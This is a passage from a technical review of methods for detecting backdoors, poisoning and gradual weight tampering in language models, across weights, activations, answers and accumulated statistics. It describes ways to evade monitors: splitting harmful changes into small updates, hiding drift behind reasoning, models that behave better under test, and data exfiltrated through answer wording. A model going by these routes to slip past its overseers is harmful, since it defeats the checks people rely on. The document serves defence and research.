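They then added a third reference, the average of 24 backdoored updates, and the overall AUROC rose to 0.721, with 0.990 for Qwen but only 0.563 for OLMo. The third reference needed many examples, since averaging eight backdoored updates instead of 24 left the AUROC at only about 0.35. Adding it also made TRACE slightly worse at its original task, lowering the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.875 in the basic setting.

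Someone could weaken a model's refusals and escape detection without using a backdoor. The damaging update that Wang, Hu and colleagues trained on harmless questions was much more similar to a closely matched harmless update than to either of two openly harmful ones. If TRACE used the harmless update and one of the harmful ones as references, and all the updates had the same length, the damaging update would score 0.18 or 0.11, depending on the harmful reference. Those scores are close to the averages of 0.103 and 0.150 for models trained on no harmful data. This calculation is rough, and a less closely matched harmless reference would give the damaging update a higher score, but it would also raise the scores of many clean updates.

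A defender could also examine the part of an update that resembles neither reference, since an unfamiliar kind of harm should appear there. But most of the differences between legitimate updates appear there too. Bao and colleagues found that even when they mixed their own harmful and harmless examples, a blend of the changes from each kind alone reproduced the result poorly, so a large remainder is normal.

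As with projection tests, the defender has to know which direction to look in, and TRACE finds one from reference examples. These should therefore include every kind of tampering the defender can produce, including fine-tuning that only makes the model more compliant. The experiments cover only training on example answers. They don't include reinforcement learning, successive stages of training, or an attacker who tries to lower the score.

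### Language models that read weights

An auditor that could read a weight change and explain it in words would not need references for every kind of harm. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from raw weights what small neural networks did. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes three days of work at the Alan Turing Institute, spent checking and extending these results and trying to find poisoned models with Astra.

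Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two language models as plain text, each with 190 million weights, and told it that one was poisoned. Astra could read the files but not run any code. The poisoned model produced gibberish whenever a trigger word appeared. When the poison had been in the training data from the start, Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs. When the researchers instead poisoned the clean model with a little extra training, Astra was right in 7 of 10. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well 17% of the time, and the researchers don't regard the result as good evidence that Astra beat chance.

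The second case is much closer to gradual distributed tampering, because the two models differed only by small changes across all the weights. The first case was easier for two reasons that would seldom help a defender. The team had trained the two models separately, so they differed far more. The gibberish also contained tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) that rarely occur in normal text, and this visibly changed those tokens' weights.

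Astra did better with LoRA updates that gave a model a harmful persona, such as a habitual liar. It picked the harmful update from a pair in 23 of 32 runs. That would happen by chance about 1% of the time if the runs were independent, but they were not fully independent because the team had trained only four personas and reused them. With backdoored LoRA updates, Astra got 13 of 32 right at one setting and 17 of 32 at another, no better than guessing. It never found a trigger or correctly described what a poisoned model would do.

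In each of these tests, Astra was told that one of two models was harmful, which a real auditor wouldn't know. This hint can help a lot. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* describes earlier tests in which a language model that could also run its own analysis code picked the backdoored model in all 17 pairs. When shown the same kind of model on its own, it flagged only 2 of 17.

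The main experiment in that paper makes the task easier by turning the weight change into a page of text. A script finds the tokens the change affects most and lists them in 80 rows, noting how many clean updates show the same effect. The backdoor made a small code-writing model send web requests to the wrong address, one ending in "invalid" instead of "test". A row that pointed to the backdoor would show that the update made "invalid" more likely where the model was about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean updates did so. Astra then read the page and a short description of what the update was supposed to change.

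Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates and 7 of 320 clean ones, and it described the backdoor correctly all 40 times. It detected fewer backdoors when the attack was more diluted, flagging 15 of 16 updates when 22% of the training examples were poisoned but 11 of 16 when 4% were. When the description of the update's purpose permitted the new addresses, Astra flagged only 1 of the 47 backdoored updates. None of the numerical audits can take a change's intended purpose into account.

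The page worked well for the kind of backdoor its author designed it around, and less well for others. Astra flagged none of the 12 updates that altered one character of an address, and none of the eight that disabled an error check. A general loss of refusals might be even harder to see on such a page, because it doesn't replace one particular word with another. Astra also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA updates, because they didn't change the part of the model that half of the page depends on.

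The task may not need a language model. A short script that read the same page also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored updates, though it raised more false alarms than Astra, flagging 26 of the 320 clean updates. In the paper's main comparison, which also varied the description of the update, Astra and the script did not differ significantly in accuracy. Giving Astra different evidence helped more, at least for LoRA. When the page instead listed how the model's predictions had changed on six ordinary coding tasks without the trigger, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 LoRA updates. Producing that page took only twelve short runs of the two models.

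## Testing activations and answers

An audit of the weights works only if the defender knows which directions of change are harmful. Running the model avoids part of this problem because its computation combines the effects of all the changed weights, so the defender doesn't need to know how much each one matters. The defender can measure the total effect by running the reference copy and the new checkpoint on the same input and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

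This total covers only the probe set, the fixed list of inputs on which the defender compares the two models. It also misses changes in layers after the one the defender reads, which may appear only in the answers. As with weights, a difference alone isn't evidence of tampering.

### Comparing activations with CANARY

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) describes an activation test that needs no examples of harmful behaviour. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that separates a model's activations into simpler features. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents many features as overlapping patterns. The autoencoder's first half turns the activations into a list of feature strengths, keeps the few largest and sets the rest to zero. Its second half rebuilds the original activations from those few. Because only a few features can be active at once, training tends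 to make each one correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a style of formatting.

The auditor first trains the autoencoder on the activations of the starting model, then runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through both the starting model and the fine-tuned one. This takes two forward passes per prompt (one run through each network) and generates no text. For each prompt, the auditor subtracts the activations at a middle layer, passes the difference through the autoencoder and removes the features that mostly reflect writing style. The score is the squared length of what remains, averaged over the prompts:

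S = average over x of ‖Δĥ(x)‖²,

where Δĥ(x) is the filtered difference. A score far above those of clean fine-tunes raises an alarm, so the auditor needs some clean fine-tunes for comparison.

Parekh fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. At every share, the score separated contaminated models from clean ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so fine-tuning alone didn't explain the separation. When Parekh switched off 16 of the features that had changed most in a contaminated model, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 70% to 10%, which is good evidence that those features helped cause the behaviour.

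The gap between contaminated and clean models barely grew with the harmful share, from 3.3 standard deviations at 1% to 3.7 at 20%. Parekh estimates that the test could detect a share as low as 0.3% in this model, but the formula behind that estimate assumes that the score rises in proportion to the share. The measurements don't fit that assumption, so the estimate is doubtful, and a defender can't use the score to judge how much harmful data went into an update.

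Parekh also claims that harmful behaviour doesn't appear in a model's output until the harmful share reaches 7.5%. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from answers to only 30 prompts, generated with a method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' predictions. A model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time has about a one in five chance of giving none in 30 prompts. The model that gave harmful answers 70% of the time, before Parekh switched off the features, had a harmful share of only 5%. Bao and colleagues found that even a 1% share made their models easier to attack. A short test of answers can easily miss a low share of harmful data, but a longer or more aggressive test may not.

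The activation test also has weaknesses. On SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, the scores of clean fine-tunes varied so much that the AUROC fell to about 0.82 at a 5% share. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86 on small LoRA updates to the Qwen model, which Parekh attributes to such updates shifting the activations less. This smaller shift may also be why Bao and colleagues' rebuilt version of CANARY scored only 0.66 to 0.73 on LoRA updates to larger models.

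A thin update is likely to be hard to detect by comparing consecutive checkpoints, because it barely changes the activations from one to the next. The defender should therefore compare each checkpoint's activations with those of the reference copy. The scores of individual prompts can also help the defender choose follow-up questions. In Parekh's experiments, the prompts with the highest scores drew harmful answers 97% of the time, compared with 23% for prompts in the middle of the ranking.

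### Checking how a model separates harmful requests

CANARY looks for any meaningful change. A more specific test checks whether a model's activations still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, as they usually do in safety-trained models. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents a tool for this called the Activation-based Model Scanner.

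The scanner uses 16 pairs of requests with similar wording, such as how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. It records the activations at the end of each request and finds the direction that leads from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. It then computes

separation = (μ₊ − μ₋) / s,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless requests along that direction, and s is the typical spread within each group. A model passes if the separation is above 3.5 and fails if it is below 2, with a warning in between. The scanner repeats the test for attempts to override the model's instructions and for requests to write malicious software and the like. The whole scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

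If the defender has a reference copy, a second check compares the two models' directions. The check passes if their cosine similarity is above 0.8 and the separation changes by less than 20%.

Messenger tested the first check on 14 models, setting the limits for each model from the other 13. The check classified 10 correctly. Two of the four errors may come from wrong labels. For example, the scanner failed a version of Mistral 7B that Messenger had labelled as safety-trained, but that model complied with 95% of harmful requests. The other two errors are more serious, as the table shows. The compliance rates are rough because they come from 20 requests and a search for refusal phrases.

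| Model | Separation | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before safety training | 0.69 | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety-trained | 5.67 | 57% |
| The same model, abliterated | 3.33 | 93% |
| The same model, "uncensored" by fine-tuning | 5.45 | 97% |
| Gemma 2 9B, safety-trained | 4.66 | 5% |
| The same model, abliterated | 4.54 | 100% |

The abliterated Gemma model had stopped refusing, but its separation was almost the same as the original's. Messenger counts this case as a success for the second check, but the published figures don't clearly support that. At the layer where the original model had the best separation, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had changed by about 15%, both within the limits. The similarity fell as low as 0.70 only at other layers.

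Both checks missed the "uncensored" Llama model. Its separation was above 4 at every layer Messenger examined, and its direction was largely unchanged. The model may still have detected harmful requests, with fine-tuning having changed how its last layers turned that detection into an answer, but Messenger didn't establish the cause. This failure matters for gradual distributed tampering because an attacker who works through training updates is more likely to produce a model like this one than an abliterated one.

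The measurements are also imprecise. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the 95% intervals for the separation had a median width of 3.4, almost as large as the passing score of 3.5. Messenger recommends judging a model by the lower end of its interval, but four of the six safety-trained models that had passed would then fail. The scanner is therefore best used as a quick first check, and Messenger advises testing the answers of any model that passes.

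### Telling harmful drift from ordinary drift

Watching several directions at once gives a more reliable result but takes more preparation. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

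They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. For each, they gave the starting model instructions that expressed the trait and others that contradicted it, and took the average difference in activations as the trait's direction. At every checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activations had moved along each direction. A statistical model predicted the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers, and a prediction above 6% triggered an alarm.

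The CANARY monitor was calibrated on four datasets and tested on 468 checkpoints from three others, using models with 7 to 9 billion weights. It missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.989. Seven random directions missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints. A monitor based on sparse-autoencoder features missed at least 32%, though it differed from CANARY in design and purpose.

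The monitor gave little early warning. In four of 24 dangerous training runs, it raised the alarm before misaligned answers crossed the 6% threshold. In 16 it did so at the same checkpoint, and in the other four it did so later. This is another reason to doubt that activations always change long before answers do.

Nghiem and colleagues also trained pairs of models on the same questions about extreme sports, with dangerous advice for one and sensible advice for the other. In Llama, training on the sensible advice moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous advice. A threshold on distance alone would have separated the two models poorly, but the pattern across the seven traits still distinguished them. Over all four models, the monitor missed 6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 1% of safe ones.

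The monitor's calibration doesn't always carry over to other models. The monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and it still missed 16% after recalibration. It also failed when the starting model was already misaligned, and recalibration didn't make it reliable. A defender who adopts a tampered checkpoint as the new starting point may therefore be unable to detect further drift.

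### A calibrated test of answers

Suppose a new checkpoint refuses 4% fewer harmful requests than the reference copy. The difference could come from tampering or from random variation in the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a five-step procedure for distinguishing the two and stating how large a shift the test could miss.

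1. **Write questions about specific kinds of behaviour.** Kaplan used 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needs, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Each had six wordings. Another 35 questions were plainly harmful requests. A separate language model classified each answer as acceptable or not.
2. **Ask both versions the same questions.** The tester compares the answers question by question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others. To estimate the uncertainty, the tester resamples whole questions, because six wordings of one question don't provide six independent pieces of evidence.
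3. **Test each model against itself.** This is the null test. Every model answers everything twice, and the true difference between the two sets is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, as chance would predict.
4. **Measure known doses of harm.** Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of harmful answers from 0% to 100%. The model trained only on correct answers served as the baseline, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning.
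5. **State what the test could miss.** The smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate. When the test finds nothing, the tester also reports the range in which the true shift probably lies.

The smallest detectable shift depended on the model and the type of question. For questions about self-interest, it was about 3 percentage points in a 9-billion-weight Qwen model that reasons before it answers, and between 6.5 and 11 points in noisier models. For harmful requests, it was between 11 and 23 points. Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many questions, so detecting a five-point fall in refusals would take roughly 170 to 760 requests instead of 35.

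Asking more questions would help much more than improving the classifier, which accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation in self-interest comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. It's also better to include questions on which the reference copy sometimes fails, because detecting a rise in misbehavior from 0.4% to 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each version.

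Combining all the answers into one score can hide a real change. In a preliminary run with 47 questions on seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score of a model trained entirely on harmful advice fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But acceptable answers fell by about 18 points on self-interest and about 16 on oversight. Because Kaplan noticed these two drops only after seeing the results, the main experiments used new questions. Acceptable answers on self-interest fell again, by 12 points. A defender should therefore report each kind of behaviour separately and allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

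The result also depends on the baseline. Training on correct medical advice reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points in the Qwen model with reasoning switched off. Kaplan didn't plan these comparisons in advance, but they fit earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. A defender who compares a suspect model only with a clean fine-tune would miss this loss. That comparison helps judge whether the new training data were harmful, but the defender also needs to compare the suspect model with the reference copy to judge whether it is still safe.

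### Reasoning can hide the change

Kaplan's most important result concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The table shows the Qwen model at five doses of harmful advice. The first two columns of results show how many percentage points the share of acceptable answers about self-interest fell, compared with the model trained on correct advice. The last column shows how far the activations moved along the power-seeking direction of Nghiem and colleagues, as a share of the movement at the highest dose.

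| Harmful share of training data | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off | Shift in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 5 | 20% |
| 50% | 1 | 15 | 49% |
| 75% | 1 | 30 | 71% |
| 90% | 9 | 36 | 94% |
| 100% | 12 | 43 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the test detected no shift until 90% of the training data was harmful. At 75%, the range of plausible shifts was within 3 points of zero. When Kaplan switched reasoning off, the same weights' share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. A tester who had only tested with reasoning on would reasonably have reported that the training had no effect. Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't reason before answering, fell by 19 points when 75% of its training data was harmful.

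A few sentences of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the fall was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points after at most 256 tokens of it. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler also seemed to hide part of the change, but that result is less certain.

Kaplan suggests several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore more of the behaviour from the original safety training. Finally, the model gave acceptable answers about 97% of the time with reasoning on, which made differences harder to detect.

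Kaplan checked how often the model reasoned its way to a bad conclusion and then gave an acceptable answer. This happened in fewer than 2% of cases, so reading the reasoning wouldn't have exposed the problem.

This pattern would suit a patient attacker. If the defender tests only the default setting, the results could stay flat through many harmful updates and then change suddenly. The damage could also appear without any new tampering if an operator shortened the reasoning to save money. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, with a single training run at most doses, so it isn't clear how much damage reasoning would hide in larger models. Still, rerunning the questions with reasoning off is a precaution that takes little compute.

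Activations gave an earlier signal here, but their readings need to be compared with those from clean models. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did. Readings from two training runs that differed only in random seed also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift, so one clean model isn't enough.

A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could defeat any set of questions. Two language models rated Kaplan's questions about 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. Answers to the more test-like questions drifted no less than answers to the others, which is reassuring about accidental drift but doesn't rule out deliberate concealment. That risk is one reason to keep a probe set secret.

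### A passed test doesn't cover the next update

Testing a model's answers shows only how its current weights behave, so it can't rule out harmful behavior after a later update. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every possible input and still behave differently after the same update. One can stay safe while the other becomes harmful after a single training step on harmless data.

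Two models can give the same answers but respond differently to training, because training acts on the weights and many different sets of weights give the same answers. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, gives the same answers with a = 1 and b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a small training step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second. The same training example therefore moves the second model's answers about 50 times as far. A large language model has far more weights, so there are many more ways to change how it responds to training without changing its answers.

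Bakman and colleagues also built language models that behaved this way. One altered version of Llama 3.2 3B gave safe answers to 95% of a set of harmful requests. After one training step on 32 ordinary examples, it gave safe answers to only 9%, while the same step barely affected the unaltered model. The researchers made these models deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces them.

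The proof concerns what a test can predict. A test after the update would have exposed the altered model at once, so the defender should repeat the tests after every update, even one whose data look harmless. The defender can also rehearse a planned update on a copy of the model, but must use the real training data because the effect depends on them. After a training step on mathematics problems instead, the altered Llama model still gave safe answers to 92% of the requests.

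When refusals fail after an update, that update may only have triggered a change that someone made earlier. The defender should therefore examine the recorded weight changes back to the last checkpoint they have good reason to trust, not just the latest set of training data.

### When access is limited

A customer of a hosted model usually can't read its activations. The best substitute is to ask questions like Kaplan's with reasoning switched off, because those answers changed along with the activations. If the provider doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off, the customer should choose the shortest reasoning available.

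Asking hundreds of questions every hour would be expensive, but checking whether a model has changed at all can be much cheaper. Some providers return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible next tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token and repeats this about ten times. The test averages the log probability of each token and compares the averages with earlier ones. To see whether chance could explain the difference, it shuffles the old and new results together many times and counts how often a random split gives a difference as large.

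This test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Across 290 altered versions of five models, its AUROC was 0.915, while a method that compares longer generated answers scored 0.670. LoRA changes were harder for every method to detect. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. However, only 23% of the model services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace, returned log probabilities.

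*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for services that return only text. It finds inputs on which two possible next tokens are almost tied and sets the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, as low as possible. At that setting, a small weight change makes no difference if one token is clearly ahead, because the model chooses that token every time, but if two are tied, even a tiny change can make the model favor one of them. The paper proves that, as the temperature approaches zero, sensitivity to small changes disappears when one token is ahead and grows without limit when two are tied, for almost any direction of weight change.

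To find these inputs, they send random prompts three times each and keep those whose replies vary. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial services they tested. Later, they send the same inputs again and check whether the mix of replies has changed. The inputs serve the same purpose for language models as sensitive images did for image classifiers. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method.

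Both tests work best when the provider has promised to keep the model fixed. They can't show whether a change is harmful, and new hardware or software can set them off, so an alarm is a reason to run the full set of questions. If the provider updates the model often, these tests will keep raising alarms that mean little, and the customer's money is better spent on repeating a fixed set of harmful requests.

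## Adding up evidence over many updates

A patient attacker can keep every update within the normal range on every test described so far. The defender then has to combine readings from many updates, so that a small, repeated push in one direction stands out from ordinary variation, which goes both ways. Whether this works depends on what the defender compares at each update and how they add up the results.

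### Comparing with the reference copy or the previous checkpoint

A stepwise comparison measures each new checkpoint against the previous one, while an anchored comparison measures it against the fixed reference copy. The two can give very different totals because the KL divergence between two models' answers shrinks much faster than the change between them.

KL divergence can't be negative, so a model with no weight change is at the bottom of a smooth curve, where the slope is zero and the height grows with the square of the distance. For a small weight change d, the divergence is about

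D ≈ ½ dᵀFd,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, this time for the model's answers on the probe set. Halving d cuts the divergence to a quarter. If an attacker splits d into T equal steps, each step has a divergence of D/T², and together the steps add up to

T × D/T² = D/T.

Suppose the whole change produces a divergence of 0.5 from the reference copy. If it is split into 100 steps, each step shows a divergence of only 0.00005, and the steps add up to 0.005. With 1,000 steps, the total is 0.0005. An anchored comparison gives 0.5 at the end in both cases.

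Ordinary updates easily hide such a small sum. Suppose a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 describes the model's answers, and the attack moves its mean by 1 over 100 updates, which by itself gives a divergence of 0.5. Each update also moves the mean at random, typically by 0.05. Without the attack, the stepwise divergences add up to about 0.125, and the anchored divergence after 100 updates also averages 0.125. The attack raises the stepwise total only to about 0.130, but it raises the anchored average to 0.625.

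Adding up distances instead of divergences hardly helps. In the same example, the total distance is about 3.99 without the attack and 4.07 with it, because random movements count in full even when they cancel each other out. Nagaraj proposes logging the sum of stepwise divergences but warns that this sum measures how active a model has been, not how far it has moved from the approved version.

A simulation by Nagaraj shows the same problem with a single number that moves at random by about 1 in total and, in some runs, also drifts steadily by 5. The total unsigned movement divided by the noise was 25.3 with 1,000 readings and 225.7 with 80,000, with or without the drift. The net movement from start to finish was about 5 times the noise with the drift and 0.8 times without it.

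Measurements of individual updates can be added up if they are signed, as projections onto a fixed harmful direction are. The projections of the updates sum exactly to the projection of the total change, so the defender can record one number per update without losing information about movement in that direction. KL divergence has no sign, so the defender has to measure it from a fixed reference model rather than from the previous checkpoint.

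The drawback of anchoring is that legitimate updates also move a model away from its reference copy. After a year of updates, the defender may want a more recent reference. Replacing the old reference with a recent checkpoint would make any tampering already in that checkpoint part of the baseline, so it is safer to add the new reference and keep comparing with the old one as well.

### Adding up small excesses

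Even a signed sum is hard to use as an alarm, because random variation makes it wander further from zero as updates accumulate. The CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, solves this by subtracting a small allowance from each reading and never letting the total fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), starting from C₀ = 0.

Here zₜ is the reading for update t, minus its average in clean updates and divided by its standard deviation. The allowance k is called the reference value, and the alarm sounds when Cₜ exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k pulls the sum back toward zero in clean updates, but a persistent shift larger than k makes it grow.

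In the university lectures *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting k to half the shift that the defender most wants to catch. For independent, normally distributed readings, no other method with the same average time between false alarms catches a shift of that size faster, by the standard worst-case measure of delay.

To compare a CUSUM with a limit on each update, suppose the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. The per-update limit triggers an alarm when a reading is more than 3 standard deviations above the clean average. The probability of this for a clean reading is 0.00135, so false alarms come once in 741 updates on average. If tampering raises every reading by half a standard deviation, the probability rises to 0.00621, and the first alarm takes 161 updates on average.

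For a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 8.01, Bourazas gives an approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund, for the average number of updates before an alarm:

(eˣ − x − 1) / 2k², where x = 2k(h + 1.166).

Here x is 4.588, which gives 742 updates between false alarms. To find the wait under a persistent shift, the defender subtracts the shift from k in the formula. With a shift of 0.5, k becomes −0.25 and x becomes −4.588, which gives 29 updates. The CUSUM detects the shift more than five times as fast at the same false-alarm rate.

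Repeating this calculation for other shifts shows where the CUSUM helps. If each reading is the signed movement of one update, the shift multiplied by the waiting time is how far the tampering has pushed the model by the time of the alarm.

| Shift in each update, in standard deviations | Updates to alarm, limit on each update | Updates to alarm, CUSUM | Total push by then, limit on each update | Total push by then, CUSUM |
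|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 741 | 742 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 536 | 265 | 54 | 27 |
| 0.25 | 336 | 84 | 84 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 29 | 81 | 14 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 | 44 | 11 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 13 | 10 |

The simple limit is faster for a shift of 3 standard deviations, taking two updates on average instead of three or four. Bourazas notes that practitioners often run both. Doing so with these settings could double the false alarm rate to about one in 370 updates.

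In a small example from Bourazas, the readings shift upward by about 0.45 standard deviations from the 11th onward. None of the 20 readings reaches 3, so a limit of 3 on single readings never raises an alarm. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 5.597 raises one at the 13th reading, the third after the shift. Such early detection was lucky, since Siegmund's formula gives an average wait of about 22 readings for a shift of this size.

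The CUSUM also gives an estimate of when the shift began, which is the first reading after the sum was last at zero. In the example, this is the 8th reading, three readings too early. A defender with a signed log of updates can use even a rough estimate to decide which updates to examine first.

### Choosing readings that a CUSUM can use

These figures change a lot if the readings aren't independent. Bourazas describes a CUSUM designed to give one false alarm in 200 readings. When half of each reading's deviation from normal carried over to the next, the CUSUM gave one false alarm in 38. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the earlier ones, using a model fitted to clean data, and run the CUSUM on the prediction errors.

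A defender should therefore feed a CUSUM the signed movement in each update rather than the anchored position of the weights, because each position includes all the earlier movement. Anchored tests of a model's answers are also suitable if most of their variation comes from fresh random sampling of the answers.

If the defender measures the reference copy only once, every later anchored test contains the same measurement error. If that error were half a standard deviation in the wrong direction, a clean model would set off the CUSUM after about 29 tests. Repeating the reference measurement 100 times would reduce the typical error to 0.1 standard deviations. According to the table, even an error that small could cause false alarms as often as once in 265 tests, so the defender should measure the reference copy very thoroughly or test it again alongside each new checkpoint.

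Nagaraj tested a CUSUM on the stepwise KL divergence of the 24-weight classifier. It raised no false alarms in 150 clean series of 5,000 steps each. When a hidden push of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.10 per step began, it raised the alarm after 7, 1 or 0 further steps, respectively.

Those pushes were large enough to show in a single step, but a push of 0.002 per step would probably never set off the alarm. As shown earlier, a change of 0.1 along the gradient had a divergence of 0.0194, so by the square law the smaller push would add only about 0.000008 to each reading. That is a sixth of the allowance of about 0.000048 per step, so the sum would keep returning to zero. After 500 steps, though, the weights would have moved by 1.0, and the divergence from the original would be 2.0. This problem comes from the reading rather than the CUSUM, and a signed or anchored reading would avoid it.

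### Watching many clusters at once

Combining evidence both over time and across the model helps more than doing either alone. If tampering shifts one cluster by 0.1 standard deviations per update, a CUSUM takes about 265 updates to detect the shift. If it shifts 100 independent clusters by that amount, all in the harmful direction, their standardised average shifts by 0.1 × √100, or 1 standard deviation, and a CUSUM on that average takes about 11 updates.

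But the defender rarely knows how many clusters the tampering affects. They can run a separate CUSUM on each cluster and raise an alarm when any of them passes its limit. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) notes that this is simple but performs poorly when a change affects many streams of data, as gradual distributed tampering does.

Xie and Siegmund (2012), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, developed a method for an unknown set of affected streams. Applied to clusters, it would work like this. For each possible starting time s, the defender adds up a cluster's readings since s and divides by the square root of their number. This gives a score U, which has a standard deviation of 1 in clean updates. Negative scores count as zero. The defender then combines the clusters into

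Σ log(1 − p₀ + p₀ e^(U²/2)),

where p₀ is a guess at the share of clusters affected. The largest value over all recent starting times is the test statistic.

The logarithm reduces the noise from clusters that the tampering hasn't touched. With p₀ = 0.1, a score of 1, which clean clusters often reach, adds 0.06 to the sum, compared with 0.5 in a plain sum of U²/2. Weak evidence like this therefore counts for little unless many clusters supply it. Strong evidence keeps most of its weight, with a score of 4 adding 5.7 instead of 8.

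Xie and Siegmund simulated 100 streams to compare several detection rules, each set to give one false alarm in about 5,000 time steps. The table shows the average detection delay when the affected streams shifted by 0.7 standard deviations.

| Streams affected, out of 100 | Strongest single stream | Mixture with p₀ = 0.1 | Plain sum over all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 59.4 | 105.5 |
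| 3 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 35.8 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 11.6 | 11.8 |
| 30 | 16.7 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 14.4 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 12.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The mixture was never far behind the best rule, so it is a sensible default for a defender who doesn't know how widely an attacker will spread the changes. Guessing p₀ somewhat too high did less harm than guessing too low. Xie and Siegmund also ran two mixtures side by side, one with a low p₀ and one with a high one, and gave each a stricter limit to keep false alarms down. When two of 400 streams were affected, this reduced the delay from 54.5 to 45.8 steps.

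The simulations assume that the streams are independent and that the shifts are all upward and begin together. As explained earlier, independence is doubtful for a language model, and the defender has to project each cluster's change onto a harmful direction to make all the shifts upward.

An attacker could break the third assumption by tampering with different clusters at different times. Xie and Siegmund suggest that an earlier rule by Yajun Mei, which adds up separate CUSUMs, could be useful when changes start at different times. Mei's rule was slower in most of their simulations, taking 103.8 steps when only one stream had shifted. A CUSUM also loses evidence during normal updates. With k = 0.25, an excess of 5 disappears after about 20 of them. If the tampering moves to other clusters, the early evidence may disappear before the later evidence appears, whereas an anchored comparison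 would still include the changes to all the clusters.

Damage may also build up gradually instead of appearing as a constant shift. If refusals weaken a little with each update, every anchored test will show a larger fall than the last. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) extends the mixture method to this case, where an unknown subset of streams starts to rise or fall at unknown rates. The extended method fits anchored readings better, while the original suits the signed movement in each update.

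### Evidence that can be checked at any time

The false-alarm rate of a CUSUM is only an average. A monitor that gives one false alarm per 741 updates on average has about a 63% chance of giving at least one in the first 741. An e-process provides a stronger guarantee because it limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts and however often the defender checks.

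The defender starts an evidence score at 1 and, after each reading, multiplies it by a factor that would average no more than 1 if nothing were wrong. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that, if nothing is wrong, such a score has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. The defender can therefore raise an alarm as soon as the score reaches 200, without fixing the number of readings in advance.

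*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) applies an e-process to a different threat. The attacker controls a server that runs the model and smuggles out data, such as the weights, by hiding it in the wording of ordinary answers. This attacker doesn't alter the weights, so the study provides no direct evidence about detecting tampering. But the statistical problem is similar, because no single answer has to look suspicious.

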